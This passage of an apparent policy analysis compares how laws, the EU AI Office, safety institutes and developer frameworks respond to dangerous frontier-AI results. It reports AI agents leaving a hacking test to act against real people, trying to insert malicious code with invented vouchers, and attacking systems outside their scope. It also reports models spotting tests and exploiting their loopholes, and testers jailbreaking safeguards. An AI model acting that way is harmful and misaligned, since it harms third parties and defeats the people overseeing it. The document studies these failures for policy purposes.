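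SB 53 also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office. The law gives the office no right to see the tests behind the summary, so the office largely has to trust the developer's conclusions.

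A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

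The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 gives neither the attorney general nor the emergency office the power to hold back a model for being dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban, which was the part of the bill that required a response to a dangerous finding. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

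Illinois has its own measure on frontier AI, SB 315. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

State rules may not last, because the federal government wants to replace or weaken them. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which did not repeal any state AI laws but created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. By May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the task force existed but other steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were too burdensome.

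Congress could override state laws, but as of late November it had not done so. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which probably improves the prospects of her version.

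### Who reports what, and what arrives late

The table covers the main reports to authorities under the EU, California and New York rules.

| Who reports | What | To whom | When | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: developer of a model above 10^25 operations | Notice that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching it or knowing that it will | List the model, demand information, test it |
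| EU: signatories of the Code | Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office | Framework after adoption; Model Report normally by market release | Ask for more, test the model, order measures, fine |
| EU: developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Investigate, order measures, fine |
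| California: developer above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Read it; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| California: any developer above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Review it and publish anonymous summaries; the attorney general can sue over violations |
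| New York, from January 2027: large frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | Review it; the attorney general can sue over violations |

The EU's notice is the only item in the table that should routinely reach an authority before training ends. The Model Report can arrive as late as the day of release, when the developer has already spent its money and announced a date. California's summaries may reach the state before release, but they can arrive up to three months after the developer made the assessment. With the length of cyber tasks that models can manage doubling every five months, a model that could manage 10-hour tasks at the start of that period may have a successor that can manage 15-hour tasks by the end.

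None of these rules requires developers to send test results to an authority during training. The AI Office can ask for them, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a "structured dialogue" in which the office can question a developer about its internal tests and safeguards. But the office has to know what to ask about, and an early notice contains little information to guide its questions. Requiring developers to submit a one-page summary of dangerous-capability tests halfway through each training run would fill much of this gap.

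### The EU AI Office on the five tests

The AI Office has very strong formal powers to access data, but in May 2026 it still depended on companies to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about another model had produced no agreement. The office can now compel access and fine a company that refuses. It can test a model only after consulting a board of national representatives, and only if it has insufficient information about the developer's compliance or is investigating a systemic risk. Its access to unreleased models remains uncertain because of the dispute over the research exemption.

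The office has more power to rule than the Dutch Signal Group or Britain's AI Security Institute. The Commission can decide that a developer has broken the Act and impose the fine itself. No minister has to vote, although the developer can go to court. Under the EU's deficit rules, by contrast, the Commission had to ask finance ministers to act, and in 2003 they refused. The Act's weakness is that it doesn't list capabilities at which a developer must stop. It requires developers to assess and reduce their risks, and the Code lets them define much of what counts as acceptable. The Commission may therefore have to argue about where the threshold is before it can rule that a model has reached it.

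Developers must answer the AI Office by a deadline, but the Commission has no matching duty to its own scientific advisers. When the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts issues a formal alert about a model, the Commission may designate the model, test it, or do nothing. Requiring the Commission to publish a reply to every alert within, say, 30 days would copy the best part of the Dutch arrangement and take very little effort.

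The AI Office can respond in many ways, from requesting documents to banning sales, but none of these responses is automatic. The Commission must normally give a developer at least 21 days to comment on its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. Christoph compares the office with the Commission's team for online platforms, which opened proceedings against X within months of getting its powers but imposed no fines in the first year. That pace would be reasonable for a dispute over paperwork, but a dangerous model could have several successors within a year. The Commission could solve this problem by ordering a temporary hold, if it is willing to use that power.

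The AI Office does not depend on developers for funding, but it belongs to the Commission, and neither its budget nor its head has separate protection. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also wants Europe to use more AI, which may make officials more willing to promote the technology than to restrain it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the office's new lead scientific adviser will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as testing.

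The AI Office comes closer to passing the five tests than any other public monitor of frontier AI discussed so far. It has the power to investigate and act. The main doubts are whether it will have enough skilled people to use that power, and whether the Commission will use it against a powerful company when nothing obliges it to.

### Objections to reporting

Industry groups complain most about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at a debate that inconsistent state rules fall especially heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption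 of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of reports on frontier training.

The thresholds keep small companies out of most of these rules. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Even if the reports cost $1 million, they would add less than 1 per cent to that. Schruers's argument about inconsistency is stronger. A developer can meet both states' deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger, but complying with two definitions of an incident is harder. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said in the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections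 in federal law. That would give companies a single standard without weakening protections.

Developers also worry that a report on a training run could reveal valuable methods to rivals. The EU's rules bind officials and outside experts to confidentiality, and California exempts the reports it receives from its public records law. This protects developers but prevents outsiders from checking whether the authority understood a report or acted on it. Publishing the date of each report and the authority's reply, without the technical details, would be a fair compromise.

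Most reports do not require anyone to hand over a model, but leaks are more dangerous when an authority holds the model itself. A thief who copied the weights from a government computer could use the model without the developer's safeguards. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any access it received, its spokesman gave no specifics. The July regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols, but the Commission's power to switch off a developer's logs could remove the record that would expose a thief. The simplest precaution is to test models on the developer's own computers while the Commission keeps a separate log.

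An authority may collect reports that nobody on its staff can understand. Christoph warns that the EU could end up with paperwork that satisfies the law without producing useful safety information. The risk is probably higher in California, where an emergency office receives summaries of a highly technical subject. Longer reports would make this worse. A short form could instead list the same few figures for every model, such as compute used, scores on dangerous-capability tests and the number of staff using the model. An official with modest training could then notice a sharp change and call in an expert.

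## Safety institutes and international scientific reports: mandates and record

That official would probably call an expert at a safety institute. Governments also hear from scientific panels, which summarise other people's research and do no testing themselves. Neither the institutes nor the panels can make a developer do anything.

### Britain: access by agreement

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million of public money, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. No Act of Parliament sets out its powers or protects its budget, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the country still has no comprehensive law on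 AI.

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Developers usually fit their models with filters that block dangerous requests. As a trusted partner, AISI can test with some of these filters off to learn what a model could do without them. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, reports that AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that are not available to the public.

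This work probably improves the safeguards. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

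Voluntary access has been patchy from the start. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, writes that leading developers promised it in 2023. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the promise, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any model before launch.

In September 2026 the obstacle to British testing was the US government. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

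Accounts differ on how much access AISI had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked all testers outside the US, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent. AISI can therefore lose access to a model even if its developer isn't hiding anything.

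### The United States: one centre, three names

The American institute opened in 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, with Elizabeth Kelly as its head. That August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Haven points out that the announcement of the agreements specified no consequences for a developer that ignored the results and did not define which results would call for action.

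In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the industry's main point of contact in the government. He described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science" in the title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In autumn 2026, after President Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change seems to have been mostly a change of wording. The centre's page today lists almost word for word the duties that SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

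NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* sets out the current mandate. The centre may make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Its officials may be honest both in testing American models and in defending their makers from foreign rules, but an alarming test result would make that defence harder.

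The centre's published work has the same emphasis. Every 2026 assessment of a named model in NIST's news list concerns a Chinese model, including one of Kimi K3 that the centre did jointly with AISI. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, and the first two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad.

Unpublished tests can still be useful. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which let an attacker get past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A developer doesn't need a law to make it act on flaws like these, because they are embarrassing and easy to fix. Voluntary compliance would be less certain if a finding required a three-month delay.

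The centre's future is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client note *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes of leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and answer directly to the president and his chief of staff. A developer with a worrying result may therefore be unsure whether to contact the centre or the force.

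### The network of institutes

Britain and the US also belong to an international network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has since replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Its members run joint tests and compare methods. According to AISI (2026), they met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice.

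Shared testing methods matter because if two institutes test the same model in different ways and disagree, its developer can quote the more favorable result. The network has no power to resolve such disagreements, and China, the main rival of the US in AI, is not a member.

### August: agents that acted on real people

In late July 2026 AISI was running a routine hacking test on simulated networks. Seven models made 122 attempts at it as agents, meaning that they used tools and worked through many steps on their own. In ten attempts an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions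 had caused harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 attempts (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The attempts were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and allowed open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

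AISI was responsible for these agents, so it had to monitor itself. The behaviour began on 25 July. A general security alarm detected it on 28 July, and staff shut down the test within an hour. AISI admits that it had nothing in place to monitor the agents as they worked. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A trigger for review would have helped, such as a rule that AISI must reassess its precautions whenever a model outperforms its predecessor by a given margin.

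No British AI law required anyone to respond to the finding, but several organisations did. AISI published it within a week. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI worked with the software-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and tell the affected users. OpenAI published its own account, noting that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, and in October it described its new security measures and its research into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

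These responses were useful and required fairly little of developers. AISI, which needed to repair its own reputation, did most of the work, and no developer had to withhold anything from release.

The British government responded on 12 October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of their own. Narayan promised to amend a cyber security bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be identified and reported. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack.

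### September: the same behaviour in simulation

AISI then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public, would attack software outside the scope of its task. This time the internet was simulated too. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra occasionally did so even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly which systems it could touch. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

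The filters were off again. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. An agent might attack more freely if it knows the setting is simulated, or behave better if it suspects a test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* had said that, across the company's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. AISI found that Astra completed this kind of attack more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI was summarising many tests and AISI was examining one type of behaviour. But no official had the job of deciding between them for a minister who wanted to know whether the new model was safer than the old one.

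Again, nobody had to respond to the result. No developer or government had agreed beforehand on a rate that would be too high, so a higher or lower score would have had the same formal consequences. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main safety document for the model, on 3 September, as the release began. AISI published its result on 28 September. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks, which is a fair reason to leave the model on sale. It added that developers may also need to isolate and monitor their agents, and that both precautions could become less reliable as models improve.

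### December: a test that was supposed to last

AISI's next big result came on 1 December, when it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate weakness. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in.

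| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models came out less than three months apart, and in that time the cost of a successful attack fell by about 60 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a fault in a router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

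AISI told the prime minister before it published. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

The most specific response was advice to possible victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that they should deal with vulnerabilities within hours and disconnect old systems they cannot monitor. The advice is sensible, but it gives a hospital's small IT department more to do than the company that built the model.

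The Zero Energy test would have made a good trigger for action because it measured something important and AISI had publicly said how long it expected the test to last. A developer could have promised to delay general release for a month if a model broke in sooner, so that the NCSC and the operators of essential services could prepare. No developer had made that promise, so the result was mainly a surprise.

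### Washington acts without a trigger

In the summer of 2026, the American government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it had no agreed rule for doing so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls this "improvised regulation" and attributes it to fears about hacking. The administration had publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, but officials admitted privately that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. In August the government introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

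These interventions are good evidence that a government can slow a release without years of lawmaking. A government that is alarmed enough can move quickly, and developers that want its goodwill have reason to cooperate.

But if officials improvised, a developer could not know beforehand which capability would lead them to intervene, or what they would require before ending the intervention. Outsiders could not check whether two equally dangerous models got the same treatment. Firms that expect to be judged case by case may put more effort into their relations with officials than into their safeguards.

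Officials may also disagree among themselves. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that in early September Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later a senior Pentagon official called the company a "supply chain risk". They were talking about different matters, as the Pentagon's dispute was over military uses of Anthropic's models, but the company's standing with the government evidently varied by department.

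Such an intervention also requires an official who wants to act. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. If he believes this when the next alarming result arrives, nothing commits his government to intervene again as it did in the summer.

### The International AI Safety Report

The leaders at Bletchley Park also asked for a shared account of the science. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

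More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and part of its secretariat works at AISI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The nominating countries they list include China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. American researchers did help write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

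The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It aims to help with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to judge. Governments that act too early may be stuck with rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The edition also warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. More testing of the same kind might not resolve the dilemma, because the results may become less reliable as models become more capable.

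A trigger is one way to handle the dilemma, because people can decide now what evidence would be enough and act when they see it. Bengio and colleagues could help without making recommendations by stating, for each risk, which observation would most change their assessment and how likely they think it is to occur within a year. Governments would then choose the response. The second edition moves in this direction by including forecasts and specific scenarios.

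Timing is a bigger problem, because thirteen months passed between the first two editions. At the doubling times AISI has measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about three- to sixfold in that time. Outside specialists, the advisory panel, industry and civil society all review the drafts, which makes the text more trustworthy but delays its publication. The team published shorter updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025. Such updates keep up with AI development better, but they are still too slow to affect the release of a particular model.

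### The UN panel and the climate precedent

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must produce a yearly report that informs policy without recommending specific policies, and the first was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel covers a wider field than Bengio's team, who narrowed the second edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work.

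Both bodies resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own and its findings are not binding, but it has had considerable influence. Its first assessment came out in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention, and its reports informed the Paris Agreement of 2015.

Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but governments find it awkward to deny a sentence they have already accepted. Bengio's report doesn't need government approval, so it can be published faster and worded more frankly, but ministers can more easily ignore it. The IPCC's work also informs a regular review under the Paris Agreement, in which countries assess their collective progress every five years and then submit new national plans. No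 treaty sets up a similar review for either AI report.

The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for frontier AI. In December 2015 governments invited it to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and it delivered the report in October 2018, nearly three years later, which was fast by its standards. Scientific panels are better at building agreement on what the dangers are and how to measure them, so someone closer to the models has to watch for when a danger arrives.

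### How the monitors do on the five tests

| Monitor | Can it see? | Can it rule? | Must anyone answer? | Is a response attached? | Are money and tenure safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Often, by agreement | No | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | Often, by agreement | No | No | No | No |
| Network of institutes | What members share | No | No | No | Depends on members |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | No | No | No | Partly |
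| UN panel | Mostly published research | No | Governments discuss it | No | Partly |

AISI and CAISI see the most, but they are also the easiest to redirect. The American centre has had three names in under three years, each new one chosen by the administration whose policies its findings might embarrass. AISI has had more stable support, but ministers decide its budget and could change its purpose without a new law. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* promises that its findings will "inform policy decisions", but this does not require ministers to act on them.

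UN panel members have some protection because they serve fixed terms and no single government can dismiss them, but they have the least access to unreleased models. Bengio's team was free to decide what its text said, but it depends on hosts willing to pay for a secretariat.

### Should monitors stay powerless?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving these bodies as they are. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models without some of the usual filters partly because it cannot use the results to fine them. If a bad result could block a launch, company lawyers might vet every exchange, and the testers might see only what the law required. A monitor with little power can also be candid at less risk. AISI could admit that its July test was badly designed without giving a developer grounds to overturn a ban.

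The scientific panels have even more to lose from telling governments what to do. Experts nominated by China, Saudi Arabia and Britain were able to advise on the same text partly because it contained no policy recommendations.

The tests are also immature. Faulty instructions affected the results AISI published in August, and a faulty router affected those it published in December. These defects were minor in research but would be serious in a procedure that automatically took a product off the market.

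Voluntary access proved least reliable when new models were arriving and officials were nervous about them. AISI published three alarming findings in four months, frankly and with careful reservations, but no developer or minister had to reply to any of them. This lack of a duty to respond is a bigger problem than any shortage of candour. Bank examiners can close a bank and still see its accounts, because their access comes from the law rather than the bank's goodwill.

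Secrecy makes the lack of power worse. AISI argues that a state body, unlike private testers, can use national security information to judge how dangerous a model is. But it can hardly publish such a judgment, so the press and public can't put pressure on anyone to act on it. A monitor with secret evidence therefore has a greater need for a formal right to an answer from those it warns.

A government could also separate coaching from judging, as the designers of the Dutch monitoring system advised. AISI could keep helping developers find flaws, with a legal right to see new models, while another body ruled on whether a model had reached a trigger.

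An even smaller change would be to require the government to answer an AISI warning publicly within 30 days, or privately to a parliamentary committee if the evidence was secret. Britain's Climate Change Committee already has a similar right to a reply.

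## Developers' safety frameworks: what the texts promise

Unlike these public bodies, developers can specify in advance how they will respond to a test result. Their published safety frameworks contain most of the responses promised for a dangerous AI model. The companies also judge their own test results, so the strength of these promises depends heavily on how much discretion the wording leaves them.

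### From the first frameworks to the Seoul summit

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards required at each. The levels are loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

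OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed late that year. OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, after allowing for its safeguards. Under the rule quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to have such frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The pledge, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

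Each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could comply by setting them high. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, the UK government announced. Two and a half years later, a British parliamentary committee still listed the lack of defined thresholds as one of the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

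Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, wrote the Carnegie primer after the summit. He argued that people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it requires costly safeguards only if the dangerous capability appears. He also hoped companies would try out rules that governments could later enforce. This has partly happened. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to these frameworks.

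### Hacking ability in three frameworks

Hacking is a useful ability to compare because it produced the most alarming results in AISI's tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) lists it as one of three "tracked categories". A model has High ability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It has Critical ability if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, as The Decoder reported. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, which must halt until OpenAI has worked out safeguards good enough for that level.

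Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. A model could break into AISI's Zero Energy network on every attempt without reaching any of them. The policy notes that Anthropic may still hold such a model back whenever it sees fit, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

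Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reached the level for hacking if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The current text is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). According to a summary by the tracking site ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

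All three companies were among the eight, out of twelve, whose policies contained conditions for halting development, according to an older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows how much the conditions for hacking vary.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as dangerous hacking ability? | No threshold | Automating attacks on defended targets (High) or critical systems (Critical) | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm (2025 wording) |
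| Who inside rules? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | An internal governance body |
| What safeguard is due? | None specific to hacking | Protection against misuse and theft | An approved safety case, plus security measures |
| Must training stop? | No | At Critical, until safeguards are ready | The policy has halting conditions, by METR's count |
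| Who outside learns of it? | The public, through a Risk Report every three to six months if it covers hacking | The public, through findings published with major releases | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk (an aim in the 2025 text) |
| Who may change the text? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, after the advisory group's review | The company |

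OpenAI's promise about hacking is the clearest of the three and the only one that plainly covers training. But none of these texts contains a figure, such as the length of task a model can complete or its success rate on a named test. A company under pressure could argue about whether a target was "reasonably" well defended, much as Dutch water managers could argue about how often a lake must fall short to do so "frequently".

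At each company, the people who decide whether a threshold has been reached are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's board committee can in principle overrule the company's executives. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, receives regular briefings and can demand an outside review. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises Google DeepMind's new security standard but calls the framework's governance section thin, with limited accountability to outsiders.

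### A trigger with numbers in it

Anthropic has come closer to an exact trigger for the automation of AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

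Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

To reach the threshold, the pace of progress has to be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold has not been reached because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic settled this point in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult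 to operationalize".

Well-informed people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when it is defined numerically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a doubling. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that it had now met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

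Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, and testing its models for dangerous tendencies. It must also publish its findings, subject to outside review. It does not have to stop training while it does this, except in circumstances that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic also gives more people a chance to object. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. If employees behave like the volunteers in the laboratory, showing the evidence to many people makes it more likely that someone will speak up. The policy also requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information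 that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer has 30 days to comment, but the company can go ahead in the meantime and has no deadline to reply.

### How the promises changed

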